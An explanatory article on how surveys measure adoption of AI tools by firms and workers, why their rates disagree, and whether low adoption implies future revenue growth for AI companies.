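# Does low adoption of AI tools mean the market has room to grow? What adoption surveys measure and what they imply for revenue

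## What is the argument from low adoption to future growth?

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code and images on request. They reached a mass audience after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and firms and households have since adopted them at very different speeds. Statistical offices, banks and researchers track this with an adoption rate, also called penetration, which is the share of a given group of firms, workers or households that uses or pays for AI in a given period. A rate for firms over two weeks and a rate for workers over a year can differ widely and both be correct.

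Many published adoption rates are low, and investors, bank analysts and AI companies often treat this as good news. They reason that if only one firm in ten uses AI, the other nine have yet to start, so most of the growth in sales is still to come. A lot of money depends on whether they are right. *Investors bet on AI boom* (The Economist, November 2025) reports that big technology firms will spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the firms would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify that spending, compared with about $50 billion at the time.

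### How investors and AI companies make the case

An investment column published in July 2025 started from the figure that fewer than one in ten businesses used AI. A successor in 2026 started from 18% and reached the same conclusion.

Banks make much the same argument. UBS's *Overall AI adoption is far from a peak* (2025) cited the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, in which the share using AI rose from 5.7% at the end of 2024 to 7.4% and then 9.2% in the following two quarters. It said that adoption and monetization trends "should underpin the next leg of the AI rally". Elsewhere that year, UBS cited the rising rate to support its forecast that spending on AI computing would grow 30% a year from 2024 to 2029, which would nearly quadruple it. By September, the bank was also comparing AI with smartphones. UBS's *Rising AI adoption points to next phase of growth* expected the share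 of firms using AI to pass 10% by the end of the year, and noted that smartphone penetration rose to 68% in the five years after it passed 10%.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush Securities, argued that AI shares had room to rise because only 3% of US companies had adopted the technology, according to the finance site Parameter. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Census rate, which was already above 7% in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Wedbush's analysts also cited the early stage of adoption to reject talk of a bubble.

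In *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here*, Jeffrey Roach, chief economist of the brokerage LPL Financial, looked at payment records from the corporate-card company Ramp, which showed a recent decline in adoption among small and medium-sized firms. He attributed the decline to temporary worries about growth and inflation and concluded that these firms had "a lot more upside". UBS was optimistic because adoption was rising. Anyone who would draw the same conclusion from rising and falling adoption must be basing it at least partly on something other than the adoption rate.

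AI companies make the claim about themselves. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that "Adoption drives revenue", and called the opportunity in closing the gap between what AI can do and how people use it "large and immediate". By July, when OpenAI had more than a billion active users, Friar's message in the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) was "We are still early." Friar has an interest in making this argument, as do brokers who recommend shares.

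The argument for future growth starts from the fact that most firms do not yet use AI, and those that start tend to use it more over time. The tools also keep getting better and cheaper, which attracts buyers who did not find last year's version worth the trouble. Earlier technologies grew from small shares to large ones, though sometimes slowly. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. A seller of AI could therefore multiply its revenue through new customers alone, even if existing customers never spent more, and heavier use would add to that revenue.

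### From a count of users to a sum of money

An adoption rate is a percentage of firms or people, and revenue is money. A simple identity connects them:

revenue = potential customers × share that adopts × share of adopters that pays × average spend per payer

Average spend is quantity times price. The quantity may be seats (paid licences that each let one employee use a product) or tokens (the word fragments AI companies count to measure use of their models).

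The first factor is potential customers, who make up the addressable market. This group includes only those who could plausibly buy the product, not everyone who does not yet have it. Surveys usually sample all firms or all adults instead. Suppose 10% of all firms use AI, but only 40% could ever have a use for it. Then a quarter of potential customers have already adopted it, and the number of adopters can at most quadruple, not grow tenfold as the 10% rate alone would suggest.

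Companies raising money use a related term, total addressable market (TAM), for the yearly revenue a seller would earn if it captured its whole market. Nolan (2026) reported, in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth $30 trillion*, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its TAM exceeded $30 trillion, which is close to the GDP of the United States. The company reportedly started with all the work that AI models could do, whereas a software firm would usually start with what customers spend on software. In July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, about 0.2% of $30 trillion. This is the low-adoption argument in its simplest form, and the percentage depends heavily on the market size used as the denominator.

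Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC defended the logic to Nolan, arguing that if a tool does a job from end to end, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". But Brunicki also expected professional investors to ignore the figure and build their own forecasts from contracts and products. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, called a bankers' estimate of $22 trillion for Elon Musk's AI company xAI "more hallucination than estimate". Damodaran instead calculated the revenue Anthropic would need to justify its rumoured price of $2 trillion. If the AI market matures in ten years, Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion a year, assuming an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a cost of capital of 10%. That is about 18 times its annual revenue pace in July 2026.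 To justify such a price, the company would have to capture much of the market's potential growth at high margins.

The identity also separates two sources of growth. The extensive margin is growth from new users or customers, and the intensive margin is growth from existing ones using or spending more. Over a year, a seller's revenue changes by what new customers spend, minus what departed customers used to spend, plus the change in spending by those who stayed. An adoption rate reflects only the arrivals and departures, and does so imperfectly, because a person who moves from a free plan to a paid one is a new customer but not a new user.

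Adoption and revenue can grow at very different rates, as a hypothetical market of one million potential customers shows. If 10% adopt, half of the adopters pay, and each payer spends $1,000 a year, annual revenue is $50 million. If adoption then doubles to 20%, but only a quarter of the new adopters pay and they spend $400 each, revenue rises by $10 million, or 20%. If adoption instead stays at 10% and every existing payer doubles their spending, revenue reaches $100 million.

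Greater use of AI may not raise revenue if prices fall. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Customers must now use five times as many Luna tokens and 25% more Terra tokens for OpenAI to earn as much from each model as it did before. Friar expects cheaper AI to make more work worth doing, which may well happen, but the adoption rate cannot be used to predict whether use will rise fivefold.

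### What has to be true

Four premises carry the argument from a low rate to higher revenue, and each concerns a different part of the identity.

The argument depends on the adoption rate measuring actual use. The Census survey has asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, and an owner who uses a chatbot to draft emails might reasonably answer no. Roach concedes that payment records miss free tools and employees who use personal accounts for work. If a low rate comes from undercounting, some of the supposed future users already use AI. They may start paying for it one day, but so far they have managed without doing so.

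The argument works only if non-users are potential buyers. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that about one in six British businesses uses AI and that most businesses have no active plans to adopt it. Roach sees hotels and restaurants as an opportunity because their adoption is low. That may be right, but a restaurant may also have few tasks for a language model. The low rate alone is equally consistent with both explanations, so finding out which is true requires asking the restaurants.

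Adoption also has to continue toward a high ceiling, the share of the population at which it finally levels off. From a rate of 9.2%, a ceiling of 90% leaves room for nearly ten times as many adopters, while a ceiling of 20% leaves room for about twice as many. The electric motor is an encouraging precedent, but the Economic Innovation Group notes that only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used industrial robots sixty years after the first one was put into use. Timing also matters, because an investor who is right about the ceiling can run out of money before adoption reaches it. In 2023 analysts at Goldman Sachs, who cited an adoption rate of only 4% from a 2021 survey, observed that the productivity effects of the electric motor and the personal computer appeared in national statistics only once about half of American businesses had adopted them.

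Lastly, new users have to bring in revenue in proportion to their number, and there are reasons to doubt this for AI. Anthropic's five largest accounts supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, and its net revenue retention was about 900%. This means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, which is growth on the intensive margin.

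OpenAI's *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports a milder pattern among people on individual ChatGPT plans, who send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Fortune (2026) reported that business users of OpenAI's products were also sending 30% more messages than a few months before. But more messages on a flat monthly subscription don't bring in more money unless the customer moves to a more expensive plan or sees more advertisements.

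Friar's own figures complicate the slogan that adoption drives revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue was therefore roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. Friar concludes from this that the company could have won customers faster with more computing capacity. If so, computing capacity limited revenue, and the number of firms still without AI had little effect on it.

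### The opposite reading: weak uptake as weak demand

Low adoption of AI tools may mean that many potential customers have yet to discover them, or that people do not much want them. The Economist took the second possibility seriously in an article of November 26, 2025. The economist Timothy Taylor records on the blog Conversable Economist (2025) that the original headline was "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening" and that the subtitle included the phrase "flatlining business adoption".

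The Economist used the same Census survey as UBS and weighted each firm by its number of employees. It estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at firms with more than 250 employees. It concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy" three years into the boom. Other data seemed to support this. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues had found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June. Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues estimated that 12.1% of working-age adults used it daily at work in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. In Ramp's records, adoption had risen sharply to 40% of firms in early 2025 and then levelled off.

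Pixel Envy's *A Questionable A.I. Plateau*, a blog post, objected that these metrics were "all over the place", and they do count different things: any use at work, daily use at work, and payment by a firm. Even the Census figures can show adoption rising or falling, depending on how firms are weighted. The rate that counts every firm equally had doubled from 5% at the start of 2024 to about 10%, and Taylor noted that the biggest continuing rise was among firms with one to four employees. Small firms are numerous but employ few people each, so their gains can raise a firm-weighted rate while losses at large firms lower an employment-weighted one.

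The Economist allowed that the pause might be temporary. Firms might be delaying investment because of trade wars and uncertain interest rates, and the spread of home computers also slowed in the late 1980s before it took off in the 1990s. The less benign explanations were about what firms had learned from trying AI. In a survey by the software company Dayforce, 87% of executives used AI on the job, against 57% of managers and 27% of employees. This gap is consistent with middle managers setting up AI projects to please their superiors and quietly dropping them later. In a poll of executives by the consultancy Deloitte and a research centre at Hong Kong University, 45% reported returns below their expectations and 10% reported returns above them. If non-users hear about such results and stay away, they differ from the non-user in the UBS analogy, who just hasn't bought a smartphone yet.

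The two camps disagree about demand, but both assume that revenue depends on adoption. Friar says "Adoption drives revenue", and the article concluded that the revenue needed to justify the investment would "remain out of reach" until adoption accelerated rapidly. Revenue did accelerate in the following months. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026, above the $50 billion that The Economist had given for AI revenue as a whole. This growth counts against the view that demand was flimsy, but it does not vindicate the argument from low adoption unless the money came from firms that had previously been without AI.

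## How does the US Census Bureau decide that a firm uses AI?

The Census rate that UBS and The Economist relied on comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Someone at the firm fills in an online form, answering "yes", "no" or "do not know" to a question about whether the firm used AI in the past two weeks. The Census Bureau does not edit the answers, so it counts a firm as using AI if the person filling in the form thinks it does.

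### From 1.2 million firms to one percentage

The survey covers nearly all American businesses that have employees and take in at least $1,000. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations, government bodies and a few other groups. It also leaves out self-employed people who have no staff.

Every year the Bureau draws an entirely new sample of about 1.2 million of these businesses and divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It invites one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets an invitation every 12 weeks. Invitations come by letter or email, and responding is voluntary. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025) gives the average completion time as nine minutes.

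Most firms don't answer the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered across the six panels, or a little under 20,000 for each two-week survey.

The Bureau then weights the answers to account for firms that didn't respond. It groups firms by state and size, and again by industry and size, and gives more weight to respondents from groups that answered less often. The published rate is the total weight of the firms answering "yes", divided by the total weight of all firms that answered the question, including those that chose "do not know". A firm's weight reflects how many firms it represents, not how many people it employs, so the published rate is firm-weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a rate of 18% for the winter of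 2025–26 when every firm counts equally, and 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Weighting by state, industry and size cannot correct for other differences between firms that respond and firms that don't. If, among otherwise similar firms, those using AI were 1.5 times as likely to respond, a published rate of 18% would correspond to a true rate of about 13%. This bias is hypothetical, though an online form could well put off the firms least comfortable with software. The Bureau's published margins of error would not include this bias, because they cover only random variation from sampling.

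### Three questions under one name

The Bureau has worded its AI question in three ways since September 2023. The software developer Willison (2026) compares them in a blog post, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In the table below, the rates before November 2025 come from *AI and Employment*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026). The later rates come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), in which the consultancy Kent Applied compiles the Bureau's releases.

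| Key phrase | When the Bureau collected answers | National rate in the first and last surveys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to early October 2025 | 3.7% and about 10% |
| "in any of its business functions" | November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | 17.3% and 24.6% |
| "use Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | From October 19, 2026 | 24.2% and 25.0% (to November 1) |

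Each change of wording is a series break, which means that figures on either side of it are not comparable.

The Census Bureau's original question covered only AI used to produce goods and services. The Bureau's first article about it included this restriction in the title, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (Breaux and Dinlersoz, 2023), but people who later quoted the number tended to leave the restriction out. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) confirms that the old question was not about "simple tasks like drafting emails".

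Before changing the questionnaire, the Bureau ran two rounds of cognitive tests, which ended on June 20, 2025. In a cognitive test, a person from a business answers a draft question and then explains the answer. The interviewers asked what artificial intelligence meant to the person, which period they had in mind, and whether they would need to check records or ask a colleague. The Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* to the White House budget office says the finished version was improved to capture AI use, including generative AI, "across a broad range of business functions", which implies that the earlier questions had missed a fair amount of it.

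### Why the rate jumped in November 2025

The Census Bureau introduced the business-functions wording just after a government shutdown that had cancelled three rounds of the survey. The AI use rate was about 10% before the gap of roughly two months and 17.3% after it. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend to the old series and found it rising by 4.4 percentage points a year from August 2024. At that pace, two months of growth would add about 0.7 of a point, so the new wording accounts for nearly all of the seven-point increase.

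Economists had expected a bigger jump. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) looked at European firms, which report what they use AI for. Of those that use AI, about 21% use it in production, 35% in marketing and sales, and 31% in organising business processes. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. If American firms followed the same pattern, the 7% using AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34% used it for any purpose, and October's 10% would imply about 45%. When American firms were then asked the broader question, 17% reported using AI.

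The European comparison was right about the direction but far off about the size. The economists suspect that respondents recall fewer uses when asked one general question than when given a list of specific technologies. Another possibility is that many American firms had already been interpreting "producing goods or services" loosely. An advertising agency that drafts slogans with a chatbot, for example, is doing both marketing and production.

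The business-functions wording may still miss some use. In a supplement to the same survey, Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Worker use and firm use can each occur without the other, so neither figure is a corrected version of the other.

The investment column that argued from low adoption in 2025 started from "fewer than one in ten", and its 2026 successor started from 18%. These figures match the Census rates before and after the rewording, which accounts for most of the difference between them. The published rate for December 2025 was nearly 18%, but this doesn't confirm UBS's forecast that the share would pass 10% by the end of that year, because UBS was forecasting responses to a different question.

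### The latest readings

The share of firms that said they had used AI rose from 17.3% in the survey covering November 3 to 16, 2025, to 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, the last to use the term AI. The question was the same throughout, so its wording cannot explain the increase. Adoption also rose roughly as firms had expected. Their answers in the supplement implied that it would reach 22% within six months, and it was between 20.6% and 21.8% in the surveys from mid-May to late July 2026.

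Rates differ by firm size. Willison's averages for the six surveys up to October 4, 2026 are as follows.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
| --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The very smallest firms have a slightly higher rate of AI use than those just above them in size, and the rate then climbs steeply as firms get larger. The national average over the same six surveys was 23.3%, the same as the rate for firms with one to four employees. Tiny firms are so numerous that they largely determine the national rate. When the Census Bureau compared December 2025 with May 2026, it found a statistically significant rise only among firms with at least 20 employees, and fewer than 20% of the smallest firms were using AI. In the same spring data, the rate was 39.7% in the information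 sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

Averages over six surveys are more reliable than single surveys because they include each panel once, which keeps differences between panels from looking like changes in AI use. For example, the national rate fell from 18.9% in the survey covering the two weeks to January 25, 2026 to 17.5% in the next one, but those surveys went to different panels. The rate for the second panel had risen slightly, from 17.3% 12 weeks earlier. That panel may contain fewer AI users than the others, since its rate was again below those of the surveys before and after it in the survey to May 3. In every survey from February to mid-July, the rate was higher than it had been for the same panel 12 weeks before.

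### The falling line at large firms

A six-survey average can still mislead when the sample includes few firms. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo charted such averages by firm size in *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* and concluded that the Census data were starting to show a slowdown among firms with more than 250 employees. Fortune's *Is the AI bubble about to burst* (2025) described a dip from 13.5% to about 12% and acknowledged that it might be a blip. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies* on the news site Futurism, took the dip as one of the "signs of a major slowdown".

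The survey's sample of 1.2 million firms, which Apollo and Wilkins both cited, is the total for a whole year. A single survey goes to about 200,000 firms, of which perhaps 20,000 answer, and few of those are large. The Bureau selects the same percentage of businesses from each industry and state and makes no special effort to include more large ones. If 200 large firms answered each survey and the true rate stayed at 13%, a six-survey average would still be off by at least one percentage point about 30% of the time. The actual number of large respondents may be higher or lower than 200, but a fall of one and a half points in a group this small is weak evidence of a real decline.

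The fall, which Wilkins dates from mid-June to August 2025, also overlapped with a change in the survey's sample. The Bureau replaced the entire sample on July 14, so the averages at the peak came from one set of firms and later averages came increasingly from another. Some of the decline may reflect this replacement rather than a change in firms' AI use, and the chart gives no way to separate the two. Fortune found a useful check in the same survey's question about whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months. Those answers had not dipped, although they had levelled off below their levels in late 2023 and early 2024.

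The Economist's employment-weighted rate, two months later, depended heavily on the same large firms, so an imprecise estimate for that small group could move the total. Weighting by employment makes sense because large firms have most of the potential seats to sell, but it adds noise.

Apollo's line cannbe extended, because the shutdown interrupted the survey in October 2025 and the production wording never came back. Willison redrew the chart in November 2026 with a gap at the break. Under the business-functions wording, the average for firms with 250 or more employees was around 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% by early October. It would be a mistake to join the two halves and conclude that adoption at large firms had more than tripled in a year, from 12% to 40.7%. That mistake would be at least as bad as seeing a collapse in 2025. The rise of about ten points between February and October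 is more reliable, because both figures use the same wording. It does not prove that the 2025 dip was noise, but it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that large firms had begun to give up on AI.

### What happened when AI became "Super Intelligence"

The newest break comes from a change in federal terminology, not in survey design. In September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition, under which AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In the technology industry, however, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. A shop owner whose till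 forecasts demand for milk might reasonably be unsure whether it counts as superintelligence.

Since October 19, the Bureau has tried to limit the confusion by stating in brackets in its question that Super Intelligence was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". According to Willison's transcription, the examples also changed from technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to uses, such as "virtual SI agents for customer service".

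So far the new name has barely affected the share answering "yes". The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and 25.0% in the second. If it had kept rising at its average pace since November 2025, about 0.3 points per survey, it would have been 24.9% and then 25.2%. The shortfall is too small to attribute to the name, because with around 20,000 answers, chance alone can easily shift a rate of this size by half a point, and differences between panels add to that.

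IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on December 3 that the share of businesses answering "do not know" had risen to 13.9% after the renaming, but that nobody had established a link between the two. Some businesses were already unsure in the last survey before the change, when 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses answered "yes" and 63.0% answered "no", which leaves 9.4% who did not know.

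The renaming is a plausible cause of the rise, and the timing fits. But researchers cannot confirm this, because every firm received the new question at once and no comparison group kept the old one. The new examples, or anything else that changed that autumn, may also have contributed. Giving the old wording to a random half of the firms would be a clean test, but the order requires agencies to stop using that term. A weaker test should be possible in January 2027, when all six panels will have seen the new question. Researchers could then compare each panel's "do not know" share with its own share 12 weeks earlier.

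Until then, a rise in "do not know" answers can distort the count of non-users. If the "yes" share holds steady, the "no" share must fall by the same amount. An analyst who measured the untapped market by counting "no" answers would see it shrink, even though the share of firms reporting AI use had not changed.

### How Europe counts

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys enterprises every year about their use of information technology. The survey covers firms with at least ten employees and self-employed people, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Firms report whether they use any of eight listed technologies for any business purpose. The list includes much more than chatbots. In 2024 the most common technology was the analysis of written language, used by 6.9% of enterprises, followed by the generation of text or speech at 5.4% and speech recognition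 at 4.8%.

On this measure, 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8.1% in 2023, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Rates vary widely by country, and Bulgaria's was under 9%. Some national offices have since reported large increases for 2026. Germany's rate rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rose 17 points to 55%, and was 83% among enterprises with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

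The gap between Germany's 37% and America's 24.6% does not necessarily mean that German firms are ahead. The exclusion of very small firms probably doesn't explain it, since St. Louis Fed economists found that dropping firms with fewer than ten employees from the American data makes little difference. The list of technologies is a likelier explanation, because a respondent who would not say that the firm "uses AI" may still tick a box for speech recognition. Surveys of workers, unlike the firm surveys, find more people using AI on the job in the United States than in Europe.

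## Why do surveys taken in the same months disagree so widely?

Surveys of workers and surveys of firms are just as far apart within the United States. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from the last two months of 2025. In the BTOS, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Executives' answers to the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty implied that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI.

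*The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), gives an even higher figure, with nearly nine in ten respondents working for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and early June 2026, when the Census rate was about 21%.

Surveys already disagreed widely in mid-2024. Allen cites a 2025 review by Leland Crane, Michael Green and Paul Soto of 16 surveys, whose estimates of AI use at work at that time ranged from about 5% to 40%. Random sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. Even the Atlanta Fed's sample, the smallest of the four with 1,032 responses, should have a random error of only a few percentage points.

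### How the surveys of workers and executives work

The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) dates its first questions on generative AI to August 2024. The survey's core questions, timing and structure match those of the government's monthly labour force survey, according to the Project on Workforce's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home* (2024). Between 5,000 and 6,000 people answer the AI questions each quarter. The questionnaire defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. People with jobs then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

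The share answering yes rose from 31% in late 2024 to 41% a year later and 45% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 40.5% in the third quarter (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). By December, the consultant Brown had found no explanation for the fall (2026, *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*). Random error would rarely produce a drop of nearly five points in a survey this large, but a change in who joins an online panel might. The Census rate rose over the same months, so the surveys can differ on the direction of adoption as well as its level.

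The Atlanta Fed has run the Survey of Business Uncertainty every month since 2014. It recruits executives by telephone, confirms their position and company, and does not pay them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. In November 2025 the Atlanta Fed gave respondents a list of AI technologies and asked which their firms used. A firm counts as using AI if its executive ticks at least one.

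McKinsey surveyed people in 97 countries and weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP. The investor Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Most are senior, although McKinsey describes its participants as coming from all levels. Of the 1,490 who use AI in their own roles, 654 hold top executive posts and another 424 are executives or senior managers. McKinsey's rate is a share of respondents, each answering for an employer, so it does not estimate adoption among the world's businesses.

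### Counting firms, workers or workers' employers

A hypothetical town has a hospital that employs 910 people and nine shops that employ ten each. The hospital uses AI, and 300 of its staff work with it. Nobody at the shops does. One employer in ten uses AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 10%. The hospital has 91% of the jobs, so the employment-weighted rate is 91%. Of the 1,000 workers, 300 use AI, so the rate among workers is 30%. All three rates are correct, and they fall in the same order as in Allen's comparison, where the rate is lowest for firms, higher for workers, and highest when all employees of a firm that uses AI are counted.

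Employment-weighted rates are easy to mistake for the share of workers who use AI. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* treated an employment-weighted Census rate of 11% as the share of Americans using AI at work, which made demand look weak. That rate estimated the share of workers at firms that used AI to produce goods or services, and most of those workers may never have used it. In the same month, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, nearly four times the Census rate.

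Allen explains that the Atlanta Fed's 78% is weighted by employment, although Yotzov and colleagues describe it as a share of firms. If each firm in the sample counts equally, the rate is 69%. Even the 69% is not an estimate for all American firms, because the sample has a far higher proportion of large firms than the economy does.

An employment-weighted rate should normally be at least as high as the rate for workers, because one user is enough for a firm's whole workforce to be counted. This holds for the Atlanta Fed's figures but not for the Census Bureau's. Bonney and colleagues estimated an employment-weighted rate of 32% for the winter of 2025–26, nine percentage points below the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI. Even if every employee of the AI-using firms used AI, more than a fifth of the workers who use it would have to work elsewhere. Some may work for government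 bodies or other employers that the BTOS leaves out. Others probably work at firms that told the Census Bureau they did not use AI.

The gap between firm and worker adoption rates also exists within industries. At the end of 2025, 13% of wholesale firms used AI according to the BTOS, while 48% of workers in wholesale used generative AI according to the Real-Time Population Survey. The rates were 8% and 21% in accommodation and food, 30% and 63% in finance, and 37% and 70% in the information sector. Industries rank in broadly the same order in both surveys, but the share still to adopt differs so much that an investor could describe wholesale as having barely started to use AI or as nearly halfway there.

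### How much of the gap comes from weighting

The effect of weighting can be worked out from the sizes of American firms. The table combines Allen's figures for the shares of firms and employment in each size group with Willison's averages of the Census rates up to October 4, 2026. The rate for the smallest group is approximate because that group merges four size classes.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
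| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Multiplying each rate by the group's share of firms, and adding up the results, gives the firm-weighted rate:

0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

Using shares of employment instead gives the employment-weighted rate:

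0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

Weighting the same answers by employment instead of by firm raises the adoption rate by about 11 points. Firms with at least 250 employees account for two thirds of the employment-weighted rate but hardly affect the firm-weighted one.

These rates are from almost a year after the Atlanta Fed's survey. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau's own rates were 18% and 32%, 14 points apart. The effect is probably larger there because the Bureau can weight each firm separately, whereas the table treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 alike.

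Neither calculation comes close to 78%. Even if every firm with at least 250 employees used AI and smaller firms kept the rates in the table, the employment-weighted rate would be only about 68%. So executives of smaller firms must also be reporting much more AI use to the Atlanta Fed than similar firms report to the Census Bureau.

The unweighted answers support the same conclusion. In the Atlanta Fed's sample, 27.4% of firms have at least 250 employees and only 38.2% have fewer than 50. Applying the Census rates in the table to that mix of firms gives 31%, compared with the 69% that the executives reported.

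Allen ranks differences in samples and units of analysis as the most important reason the surveys disagree, followed by how the question is framed and how substantial the use has to be, then what respondents know, and finally the pressure to give an acceptable answer. This order fits the gap between the executives' 54% for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the 41% of workers who use generative AI. The executives' rate includes colleagues who never use the tools, so it should be higher. The order fits the gap between the Census Bureau and the Atlanta Fed less well, as the steps from one rate to the other show.

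| Late 2025 | Rate | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BTOS, any AI, firm-weighted | 18% | |
| BTOS, any AI, employment-weighted | 32% | 14 points |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, language models only, employment-weighted | 54% | 22 points |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, any AI, employment-weighted | 78% | 24 points |

Weighting accounts for less than a quarter of the 60-point difference. In the 22-point step, the rate rises even though the definition of AI becomes narrower, so the rise has to come from who answers and how the question is asked. It would presumably be larger if the Census rate also covered only language models.

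The Atlanta Fed's figures also allow a rough estimate of the firm-weighted rate. In its sample, 46% of firms used language models when each firm counted equally, and 54% when firms were weighted by employment. Allen notes that the rates were similar in all but the largest size group. If the rates were identical in the three smaller groups, and the weights match national employment, then about 39% of firms with fewer than 250 employees used language models, as did about 66% of larger firms. Since almost all firms are small, the firm-weighted rate would also be about 39%, more than twice the Census rate for AI of any kind. Weighting again explains only about 15 points of the disagreement.

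### What counts as using AI

The Atlanta Fed's list includes data processing and image processing with machine learning, text generation with language models, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". An executive can tick robotics for a machine the firm bought long before ChatGPT. Across the four countries Yotzov and colleagues studied, 41% of firms used language models to generate text, 20% used machine learning to process images, 9% used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles.

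The BTOS also covers every kind of AI in principle, but it asks one general question, which may bring fewer uses to mind than a list does. The difference between 54% and 78% in the Atlanta Fed's survey comes from firms that use something on the list but not language models. These firms may be good customers for a robot maker, but a chatbot company can learn little about its own sales from their use of robots.

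The surveys also cover different periods. The BTOS covers use in the past two weeks, the Atlanta Fed survey covers current use and the McKinsey survey covers regular use, while the main question for workers sets no period. The period makes little difference to the worker rate. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs at least once in the previous week, about six points below the rate for any use.

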